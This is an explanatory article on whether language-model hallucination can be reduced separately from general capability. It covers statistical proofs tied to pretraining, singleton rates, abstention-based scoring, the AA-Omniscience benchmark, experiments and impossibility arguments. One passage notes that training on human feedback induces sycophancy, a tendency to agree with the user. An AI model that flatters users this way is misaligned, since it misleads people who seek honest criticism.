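# Can hallucination be fixed separately from a language model's general capability?

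## What the question asks and how the quantities are measured

A large language model is a program trained on a very large collection of writing to produce text a small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. These models write fluently and are often correct, but they also hallucinate, meaning that they present plausible false statements as true.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of hallucination. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and requested a date only if the model knew it. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. The researchers also asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online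 Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", dated 2002. DeepSeek named a work on algebraic methods, at Harvard in 2005, and Llama named one from MIT in 2007. The real dissertation dates from 2001 and has none of these titles. A reader could not tell from the answers alone that they were wrong, because the titles sound like computer science and the dates are possible.

Researchers disagree about whether developers can remove hallucinations without improving the model in general, or whether hallucinations result from how language models work and can be reduced only through general improvement, if at all.

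### The two views

On one view, hallucination has identifiable causes and a practical remedy. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace it to training objectives and to tests that reward guessing, "rather than an inherent LLM [large language model] deficiency". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post announcing an earlier paper, concludes that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain, either by declining to answer or by replying "I don't know". The post adds that small models can have an advantage here. A model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

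The opposing view attributes the errors to the nature of language models. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, call hallucination "an architectural inevitability of the transformer model", the network design they take to underlie these systems. In their account, a transformer extends patterns among words and has no contact with the world the words describe, so where training text is sparse, it produces whatever fits the patterns. They argue that only an external module helps, one that checks each claim against a trusted store of facts and blocks the claims that fail. Their earlier paper, *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025), proposes such a module and describes the research community as divided along the same line.

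*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) links hallucination to capability most directly. It argues that the errors follow from the same principles that let language models generalise, much as optical illusions follow from the way human vision works. If so, eliminating the errors would also damage the ability to generalise. A milder position is that reliability improves, but only as a side effect of making models bigger and more capable. OpenAI's post lists that belief as a misconception.

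The two camps agree on some points. Kalai and colleagues accept that the first stage of training pushes a model toward false statements even when every sentence in the training text is true, a conclusion that *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already reached. Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that better incentives may reduce guessing. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates, so it isn't very useful to argue over whether hallucination is "inevitable" without qualifying the word. The harder disagreement is about whether a model has any usable signal of what it doesn't know, which a reward for abstaining needs in order to work. Ackermann and Emanuilov deny that such a signal exists, a claim that experiments can test. They argue that a low probability for a word reflects a rare pattern rather than recognised ignorance, and that "I don't know"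 is one more phrase learned from text.

### How developers train a model

The dispute is partly about which stage of training deserves the blame, so the stages need a short description.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. No labels in the text mark sentences as true or false. The model learns facts as a by-product, since storing the capital of France helps it predict the word after "the capital of France is". Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing documents but has no particular tendency to answer questions or admit ignorance.

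Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good replies and then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a person, another model or an automatic check scores them, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often intend this stage to reduce hallucination, but it can also work against that goal. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, a guide for researchers, warns that training on human feedback induces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which is a problem when a scientist consults the model for criticism.

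### Four things inside "factual grounding"

Factual grounding is the connection between what a model asserts and what is true or stated in its sources. The term covers four quantities that can vary separately, and the birthday question illustrates three of them.

One quantity is the model's parametric knowledge, meaning the facts it can recall from its weights, without documents or search. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, and models seldom get it wrong, but the birthday of the researcher Adam Kalai may appear once or not at all.

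A model's internal state can differ depending on whether the model has learned a particular date. How well a model can distinguish facts it has learned from facts it hasn't is therefore separate from how many it has learned. In principle, a model that has learned few facts could make this distinction perfectly, while one that has learned many could make it very badly.

Willingness to abstain is separate from knowledge and self-assessment. Suppose that for each question there is a probability p that the model's best answer is right, and that the model answers whenever its own estimate of p exceeds some threshold t. Knowledge determines how often p is high, and self-assessment determines how close the estimate is to p. Willingness to abstain is the threshold t, which developers can raise without teaching the model any new facts. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza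 and colleagues, 2026) builds this threshold into its scoring rule. A right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t, and abstaining scores 0. The expected score for answering is p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t, so answering scores better on average than abstaining exactly when p is above t. The paper warns that the rule supplies an incentive but does not ensure that the model has a good estimate of p.

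Faithfulness means agreement with the text supplied to the model. If a user pastes in a biography with Kalai's birthday in it, a faithful answer repeats the date from the biography, even if that date is wrong. Researchers therefore distinguish factuality errors, which conflict with the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the supplied context or instructions. Kalai and colleagues draw a similar line between extrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the training data or external reality, and intrinsic ones, which contradict the prompt. Their intrinsic example is counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and two other assistants gave answers as high as 6 and 7. The correct count is one, and the question contains everything needed to find it, so knowing more facts would not have helped.

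### Three senses of "separable"

General capability also has several components, including parametric knowledge and procedural capability, meaning skills such as reasoning, reading, coding and following instructions. Knowledge is therefore part of both hallucination and general capability. A model that learns more facts will make fewer factual errors, but this isn't a separate fix because it also makes the model more capable. The question is more useful for the other three quantities, which are self-assessment, willingness to abstain and faithfulness. Can they improve while knowledge and skill stay the same? The answer depends on what "separately" means.

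Two quantities are separable in the behavioural sense if models can match on one and differ on the other. OpenAI's post gives a clear example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly. Accuracy therefore does not determine the number of errors. But the two models are from different generations and differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show what would happen to either if its developers tried to change only how often it guesses.

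The causal sense of the question is whether training, or some other intervention, can improve one quantity in a given model without worsening the other. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple intervention on four models, in which each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Whether this is evidence against separability depends on what counts as a loss. A model that withholds a correct answer is less useful on that question, but it has lost no stored facts, and its coding and reasoning are unchanged. Losing facts or skill would be more serious. Terven and colleagues avoid that risk in one arm of their study by freezing the answering model and training a separate selector to decide which answers to release. The selector helped on the dataset that supplied its training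 questions, but on a second dataset it scored below a policy of never answering.

In the physical sense, the question is whether a model stores facts and skills in different parts. If it does, engineers might one day edit, shrink or replace the store of facts without changing the skills.

The answer may differ between senses of "separable". Even if facts and skills shared all the same weights, a filter on the model's output could still stop most false answers. Facts could also be stored in their own weights while the model remained unable to tell which facts it lacked. Evidence for separability in one sense is therefore weak evidence for it in another, but much of the public debate conflates them.

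### Counting right answers, wrong answers and silence

There are four main measures for questions with a single correct answer. Three take their names from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The fourth, the overall error share, can be calculated from two of the others.

- Accuracy = correct answers / all questions.
- Hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly.
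- Overall error share = wrong answers / all questions, which equals (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions. It runs from −100 to 100.

Sources define the hallucination rate differently, and the definition changes the results. OpenAI's post uses "rate of hallucination" for the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. On the post's SimpleQA figures, o4-mini's rate is 75% by that definition and about 99% by the definition above, because it gave a wrong answer to nearly every question it did not get right. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, the two rates are 26% and 33%.

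An invented example shows how the measures work. Three models are given the same 1,000 questions. The Guesser can answer more of them correctly than the Abstainer can, and it answers every question. The Abstainer often declines to answer. The third model, included for comparison, declines every question.

| | Guesser | Abstainer | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 450 | 300 | 0 |
| Wrong | 550 | 140 | 0 |
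| Abstentions | 0 | 560 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 45% | 30% | 0% |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Overall error share | 55% | 14% | 0% |
| Omniscience Index | −10 | 16 | 0 |

The Abstainer did not answer 700 questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 140 of them, so its hallucination rate is 20%. The Guesser ranks first on accuracy. The useless model ranks first on both hallucination rate and overall error share. On the index, the Abstainer ranks first, the useless model second and the Guesser last.

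The index ranks the models by subtracting as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. Under this rule, guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The Guesser would lead if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about 0.37 times the reward for a right one, and a model that never answered would beat both if the penalty were more than about 2.1 times the reward. Kalai and colleagues object to using any single penalty because a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a mistake about the capacity of an elevator.

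The hallucination rate and the overall error share can also rank models differently. Suppose a very knowledgeable model gives 900 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, and abstains 20 times. Its hallucination rate is 80%, four times the Abstainer's, but its overall error share is only 8%, compared with the Abstainer's 14%, so its users would see fewer false answers. The hallucination rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it doesn't know the right answer, which is closer to what "fixing hallucination separately" means. The overall error share measures how often users get a wrong answer, and more knowledge lowers it even if the model remains just as likely to guess when it doesn't know.

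Even the hallucination rate is an imperfect measure of that conduct, because abstaining at random lowers it. If the Guesser abstained on a random half of its questions, it would average 225 right answers, 275 wrong ones and 500 abstentions. Its hallucination rate would drop from 100% to about 35%, and its index would rise from −10 to −5, although it would be no better at telling what it knows. Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Random abstention halves the Guesser's coverage but leaves its selective risk at 55%, which shows that its answers are no more reliable. The Abstainer covers 44% of questions with a selective risk of 32%, though these figures also depend on both how much it knows and how well it chooses when to abstain.

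To measure separately how well a model chooses which questions to answer, researchers look at the confidence attached to each answer. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that attached 30% confidence to every answer and was right 30% of the time would be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination, so no confidence threshold could make it abstain selectively. Researchers usually measure discrimination with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

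### The AA-Omniscience benchmark

Much of the recent comparative evidence on hallucination comes from the AA-Omniscience benchmark. The version that Jackson and colleagues launched in November 2025 has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and dropped or revised those that were ambiguous or too easy. Models receive no documents or tools. The prompt instructs them to answer only if confident and states that abstaining is better than being wrong.

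A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty counts as not attempted. Partially correct answers count in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not as hallucinations, so a model can lower its rate by being vague.

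Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth on their index among the 36 they tested. In practice, the model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

The benchmark's developers tested candidate questions on models from many laboratories and kept the set hard, so an accuracy of 40% describes performance on expert questions that strong models often miss. A user with everyday questions will see far fewer errors. The benchmark also measures how readily a model abstains when clearly asked to, and most people never make that request. It does not measure faithfulness to source documents, because it provides none.

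Artificial Analysis has since changed the benchmark. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions on as many topics as before, after the firm removed questions that had become too easy or that it had published. The index is now called the Net Score, and scores from the two versions are not comparable. On the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the version launched in October 2026, a different model ranks first on each of accuracy, hallucination rate and Net Score.

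The firm also combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index, which many people use as a rough measure of general capability. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience now makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Part of the relationship between current Intelligence Index scores and hallucination rates therefore comes from how the index is calculated.

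## Why learning to predict text produces false statements

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining on true text still leads to false statements. Their proof compares two tasks, writing statements and judging whether a given statement is valid. Judging is easier in one respect, because a model that writes only valid statements must in effect have rejected all the invalid ones it could have written. If the training data give no basis for judging some kind of statement, a model that fits those data closely will write false statements of that kind. The proof expresses this idea as an inequality, whose terms help to distinguish errors that a more capable model would avoid from errors that it would still make.

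### From a language model to a classifier

The proof starts from a finite set of plausible strings, which are statements or longer documents that aren't gibberish. Each string belongs either to V, the valid strings, or to E, the errors. For hallucination, E contains every string with at least one plausible falsehood, while "I don't know" belongs to V. The training text follows a probability distribution p, which gives no probability to strings in E because the proof assumes clean data. The base model's distribution, p̂, approximates p. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to strings in E. It measures errors as a share of all outputs, including abstentions.

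Kalai and colleagues then define a test called "Is-It-Valid". A classifier receives one string at a time. Half of the strings come from the training distribution and are valid, and half come from E, with every error equally likely. The classifier has to tell which are which. Any language model can do this job without further training. It accepts a string if p̂ gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. The share of strings that it misjudges is err_iiv. The result is:

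err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid strings. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all strings above the 1/|E| threshold and the total probability that the training distribution gives to the same strings.

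The inequality holds because each kind of misjudgement by the classifier corresponds to errors in what the model writes. An error that the classifier wrongly accepts makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. For valid strings that the classifier wrongly rejects, the argument depends on δ. Suppose these strings make up 30% of the training text, which adds 15 percentage points to err_iiv. If δ = 0, the model also places 30% of its probability on strings below the threshold. Valid strings can account for very little of that 30%, since there are at most |V| of them below the threshold and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest must fall on errors.

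We can check the bound by hand on a single question. Suppose a model has read nothing about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so δ is 0 and the classifier rejects them all. The classifier is right about the errors but wrong about the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

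A model that answers "I don't know" to the same question makes no errors, and the bound allows this because of δ. If the training text always gives a date at this point, the model puts all its probability on a reply that the text never contains, so δ equals 1 and the bound falls below zero.

### Why pretraining makes δ small

Pretraining adjusts the model to minimise its cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to text that actually occurs. Suppose the strings above the threshold make up 50% of the training text but hold only 40% of the model's probability. Multiplying the probability of each of these strings by a number slightly above 1, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues calculate the slope of the loss as this multiplier moves away from 1, and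 find that its size equals δ. The slope is zero at a minimum of the loss, so a model with a large δ could still easily lower its loss, provided that it is flexible enough to approximate the rescaling.

A small δ is a weak requirement because it concerns only one threshold. A model that gave every string the same probability would have a δ of 0 despite having no knowledge. Anyone with access to the training text could estimate δ by comparing how often the model gives training samples and its own samples a probability above the threshold.

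Most published evidence on the calibration of base models concerns quantities related to δ. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares confidence with accuracy at the level of meaning, across Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. On four datasets, base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a few words or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step before answering. Post-trained models were not reliably well calibrated. These results support the assumption that plain pretraining yields calibrated answers, though neither study measures δ itself.

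The derivation does not depend on the order in which a model produces its words, although popular accounts often reduce the argument to the claim that models hallucinate because they predict the next word. The inequality relates two distributions over whole strings, and any such distribution can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities. Kalai and colleagues remark that, statistically, next-word prediction matters no more than the fact that people also speak one word at a time. A model that produced whole paragraphs at once would face the same bound if it fitted the same text equally well. Kalai and colleagues prove the same inequality in the *Nature* version, but they title the section on the proof "Hallucination from next-word pretraining", which makes it easier to think the result depends on next-word prediction.

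The same reasoning applies to network design. The abstract of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* describes the cause as unrelated to the transformer architecture or data quality. This challenges Ackermann and Emanuilov's view that hallucination stems from the transformer. A particular architecture may add errors, but replacing it would not remove the ones that come from fitting the text.

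### Facts that follow no pattern

The bound matters only where err_iiv is large, that is, where the training data don't let a classifier tell valid statements from errors. Spelling is easy to judge because it follows patterns that recur throughout the text, but birthdays follow no pattern. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already distinguished arbitrary facts from systematic ones in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). A model can use a rule to work out that 2.3 is less than 8.7 without having seen that comparison, but no rule gives the year a particular novel came out.

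To analyse arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question. The training text sometimes contains the answer and sometimes contains "I don't know" instead. To estimate how often a question will concern a fact absent from the training data, they use a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

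The Good–Turing estimate can also be used in counting species. If a naturalist has recorded 1,000 birds, the estimated chance that the next one belongs to a new species is the share of recorded birds that are the only one of their species. If there are 200 such birds, the chance is about 20%. This works because, if one record is removed at random, its species will be missing from the remaining 999 exactly when the removed bird was the only one of its species, which happens 200 times in 1,000.

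For language models, the corresponding quantity is the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the total number of training examples, including repeats. For example, a corpus that mentions 100 celebrities' birthdays eight times each and 200 other people's birthdays once each contains 1,000 examples. Its singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, even though two-thirds of the birthdays appear only once.

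The remaining step depends on what Kalai and colleagues call the "key trick" in the proof. The answers missing from the training data had no influence on the trained model, so the proof can treat them as if someone drew them at random after training had finished. Whatever the classifier accepts or rejects on those questions, it then misjudges half of its tests on average, as it did in the birthday example. Doubling this gives an error rate roughly equal to the chance of meeting an unseen fact, and the Good–Turing estimate puts that chance close to the singleton rate. With sr for the singleton rate, N for the number of training examples and |E_c| for the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, the theorem is:

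err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The bound holds with at least 99% probability. Suppose the singleton rate is 20%, each person has 364 wrong birthdays, the corpus has 100 million examples and δ is 0. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.4, so the third term is about 145.5/10,000, or 1.5 points. Subtracting both from 20% leaves an error rate of at least about 18%.

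A matching upper bound shows how close this lower bound is to the best result a calibrated model can achieve. Kalai and colleagues describe a learner that memorises every answer in its training data. On unseen questions, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. With the same numbers, its error rate is at most about 20.1%. The lower bound is much looser for small corpora because its third term allows for bad luck in sampling. With one million examples, it drops to about 7.7%, and below roughly 330,000 it no longer rules out an error-free model.

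The learner above reproduces every singleton correctly and errs only on facts missing from its training text, so the theorem does not imply that models get singletons wrong. The singletons only indicate how many missing facts there are. The 18% figure assumes that people ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it, so it is not a forecast of the error rate users will experience. That rate would be lower for someone who asks mostly about famous people and higher for a genealogist.

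Fitting the same text better therefore does not eliminate false statements about arbitrary facts. It brings δ closer to zero, which tightens the bound, but it does not change the singleton rate. More training data can help if it repeats rare facts, but it can also introduce new facts that appear only once.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* proved the first bound of this kind, in a simpler setting without questions or the option to reply "I don't know". It also derives a separate bound for each type of fact, such as references to articles, from how often facts of that type appear only once in the training text. Country capitals, which the *Nature* version contrasts with birthdays, all appear there repeatedly, so the bound for them is close to zero.

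### Other causes of error

A classifier might misjudge statements because it lacks facts, because its family of models cannot represent the right rule, or because the family can represent the rule but the classifier fits it badly. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the second case with trigram models, which dominated language modelling in the 1980s and 1990s and predict each word from the previous two. Suppose such a model has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to finish "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". It sees only "out of" in both cases, so it cannot do better than chance. They prove that err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt for questions with C choices and exactly one right answer, where opt is the lowest error rate that any classifier in the family can reach. With two choices and an opt of 1/2, a trigram model must be wrong at least half the time.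 This version of the bound has no calibration term.

Counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is a modern example. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide most of the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, spells the word out one letter at a time and reliably gets the count right. Here greater capability removes the error without the model having to abstain. But no amount of reasoning would let the model work out a person's birthday that was missing from its training data.

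Some questions are too hard for any computer to answer in practice. If a user asks a model to decrypt a securely encrypted message without the key, the model cannot tell the correct decryption from a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model will answer such a question wrongly almost every time that the training text would have given the answer. "I don't know" is a valid reply here, so the model needs to be able to abstain rather than to have more skill.

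Errors also arise when questions differ from the training text. The paper's example is "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which resembles more common questions about heavy and light materials and may lead some models to the wrong answer. Finally, base models can reproduce false text from their training data. The theorem assumes clean data, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives a minimum hallucination rate that remains even with unlimited data, as long as some fixed share of the data is wrong. Post-training reduces some errors learned from false text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

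### Why only calibrated base models must err

Kalai and colleagues write that "hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", a limit that reports of the paper often omit. They describe a simple system that never hallucinates, made from a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It answers questions in its database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and calculations such as 3 + 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. It is a very poor model of human writing, so its δ is large and the bound does not constrain it.

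Suppose the memorising learner from the upper bound replied "I don't know" to every unseen question instead of sometimes guessing. Its error rate would fall from about 20% to zero. It would still give every answer it had learned, and would lose only the guesses that happened to be right, which for birthdays is one in 365. Its δ would rise from 0 to about 0.2, because it would abstain in places where the training text states a fact. In this idealised setting, developers could remove hallucination without any loss of knowledge or skill.

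This supports treating hallucination as a separate problem, but the result depends on the learner having a perfect record of which questions its training data answered. The theorem gives no reason to think that a real network has such a record, or that post-training can use one.

### Experiments on the singleton rate

Developers of commercial models seldom publish their training data, so outsiders can't count the singletons in it. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) built datasets in which they could set the singleton rate, which they call the monofact rate. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each training fact was a list of six items from the film database IMDb: an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. The researchers varied how often each fact recurred, trained each model on 10,000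 statements and had it generate 10,000 more.

The share of false statements rose almost linearly, from about 0% to about 50%, as the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%. A perfectly calibrated model should have reached nearly 100%. Miscalibration accounts for at least part of the gap, since it also rose with the singleton rate and the theorem subtracts it. Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide to the direction of the effects rather than checking it strictly, because the exact coefficients varied widely between models and datasets.

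They then fine-tuned transformers, two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2, on 10,000 distinct invented biographies. Each biography contained a name and six other details, such as a birth date, a college and an employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster and produced fewer falsehoods.

The researchers also deliberately miscalibrated models while keeping the singleton rate fixed. In the clearest case, they trained a small T5 model on data with a singleton rate of about 28% and repeated 5% of the training examples ten times each near the end of training. The share of false statements fell by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy when prompted for particular details stayed about the same as before the change, although a model that continued with ordinary training kept improving slowly. In the GPT-2 models, repeating examples late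 increased hallucination, while repeating them early reduced it by 8–10%.

These results support the three-way relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination, and show that hallucination can fall while recall stays the same. But the improvement came in free generation, where the user doesn't specify a topic. Miao and Kearns attribute it to a shift of probability towards facts that the model has learned with high confidence. On questions about a particular person, the T5 model was about as accurate as before. All four transformers are also small and old by current standards, and were trained on short, uniform biographies.

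*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) appears at first to contradict the theorem. It examines how often current models invent codes when they match medical terms to SNOMED CT, a large catalogue that gives each clinical concept a number. The researchers estimated each concept's frequency from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. If repetition protects against error, models should invent codes more often for rare concepts, but the correlation between a concept's frequency and the share of invented codes was only −0.04.

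The measurement differs from the theorem's in two ways. The study tested models after post-training, when calibration may no longer hold. Also, discharge summaries refer to diseases by name, so mentions in them are a poor measure of how often the training text printed a disease's code number beside its name. A concept can be very common in hospitals while its code is close to a singleton in the training text. The result is stronger evidence against using everyday familiarity to predict hallucination than against the theorem.

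### Objections to the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the correct answer to each question is drawn at random, but many real facts are partly predictable. A model that has read Adam Kalai's papers could infer that his dissertation concerned machine learning without having seen its title. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* makes a similar assumption. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, state it as the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, given the training data. They add that the framework contains no notion of meaning, since a statement counts as a fact if the source of the training text could have produced it. Kalai and Vempala also allow some unseen statements to be more likely than others by up to a fixed factor, but the guarantee weakens as that factor grows.

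Keeping the stronger assumption, Das and Srivastava ask whether miscalibration alone could stop a model from hallucinating. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it assigns to statements outside its training data. Few of the possible unseen statements are true, and the model cannot tell which, so nearly all of this probability goes to false ones, regardless of the model's calibration. Miscalibration therefore helps only if it stops the model from making unseen statements, for example by leading it to abstain or to repeat its training data.

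Das and Srivastava also tested the link on models trained on 2,350 real customer reviews to generate new ones. Human and automated judges decided whether each output could pass as a review, and the share that failed closely followed the innovation rate. This is weak support, because failing to pass as a review differs from stating a falsehood.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) raise another objection in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. A true statement missing from the training data is a potential discovery, but the original assumptions treat all unseen statements alike and leave almost no probability for discoveries. They propose a "frontier" of candidate statements that the data make plausible but do not settle. A model that proposes candidates from the frontier will produce, on average, one falsehood for every discovery if each candidate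 has a 50% chance of being true, and four if each has a 20% chance.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training two families of open models on datasets with different singleton rates. The models had to propose chemical formulas for materials with specified properties, or changes to DNA sequences to produce a specified pattern of gene regulation. The test answers were newer than the models' training data. More singletons consistently led to more correct discoveries, and the relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less well calibrated. Repeating examples, the remedy that Miao and Kearns tried, might therefore make a model less inventive as well as less prone to falsehoods.

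If so, hallucination and one valuable capability share a source. But a wrong guess is a hallucination only if the model presents it as true. A chemist who asks for ten candidate materials expects most of them to fail and can test each one. Someone who asks for a birthday wants the correct date, or to be told that the model doesn't know it. A model that could tell these situations apart might keep its ability to guess while labeling its guesses as guesses.

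The assumption that each fact has only one wording matters less, because Kalai and colleagues expect additional wordings to increase hallucination. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* finds that base models are calibrated over meanings, which suggests that their calibration is not an artefact of fixed answer formats.

A more serious omission is that memory is limited. The memorising learner stores every fact perfectly, but a network with a finite number of weights may not be able to. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a model with limited memory that has seen every fact and only has to tell facts from falsehoods. Its score depends on the probability it gives to each statement being true. They prove that its best strategy is to give high confidence to every fact and the same high confidence to a fraction of the falsehoods, rather than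 to forget some facts or be unsure about all of them.

The storage needed to reduce that fraction is easy to calculate in a simple case. If falsehoods greatly outnumber facts, a memory that recognises every stored fact and accepts a share ε of falsehoods needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. That is about 6.6 bits per fact for accepting 1% of falsehoods, and about 10 for 0.1%. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so even at the 1% rate, between three and four wrong dates per person would look as certain as the right one. Guo and Li observed the predicted pattern in small transformers they trained on random strings, and in larger pretrained models they fine-tuned on made-up identifiers and real ISBNs.

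Under these conditions, confidence no longer separates all the facts from all the falsehoods, so a stricter threshold for replacing guesses with "I don't know" cannot remove the remaining hallucinations without also rejecting some facts that the model has stored. Guo and Li add that language and reasoning need the same memory as random facts, and usually get it because they do more to lower the training loss. Fine-tuning on a particular set of facts can shift some of that memory back to them, and supplying the facts in a document avoids the need to store them.

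## Arguments that no language model can be free of hallucination

The bound on calibrated base models has an exception, because a model can avoid errors by abstaining where its training text would have stated a fact. Several researchers make the stronger claim that every language model must hallucinate whatever its developers do, though they don't all mean the same thing by it. An argument that every model must sometimes give a false answer does not establish that every model must often give false answers to ordinary questions. A model that gives a false answer to one question in a billion still hallucinates, but few of its users would notice. The arguments also differ in whether "I don't know" counts as an error, and some fail if it doesn't.

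### A wrong answer for every model

The most cited argument comes from the theory of computation. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) imagine a world in which a ground-truth function f gives exactly one correct output f(s) for every input s. They treat a language model as any program that eventually returns an output for every input. Its developers can train it on as many correct pairs of s and f(s) as they want. The model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f(s) for at least one input s.

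The proof uses diagonalisation, Georg Cantor's method for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a numbered list of models and a numbered list of all possible questions. Each model appears many times, once for each stage of its training: untrained, after one example, after two, and so on. The invented table below shows the first four rows and columns, with numbers as answers.

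| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **6** | 1 | 3 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 7 | **9** | 2 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 | **8** |
| Truth | 5 | 7 | 10 | 9 |

Each true answer in the last row is the bold diagonal number in that column plus 1. The true answer to question 0 is model 0's answer plus 1, so model 0 is wrong on question 0, although it is right on question 1. In the same way, every model on the list is wrong on the question that shares its number. More training doesn't help, because the retrained model already has its own row.

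One wrong answer per model might not matter much, so Xu and colleagues prove a second theorem, in which the true answer to each question must differ from the answers of all the models up to that point on the list. In the table, the true answer to question 3 could not be 2, 3 or 8. Each model is then wrong on every question from its own number onward, so it makes infinitely many errors. A third theorem applies the same construction to a list of one model, which shows that for any computable model there is some computable truth on which it errs infinitely often.

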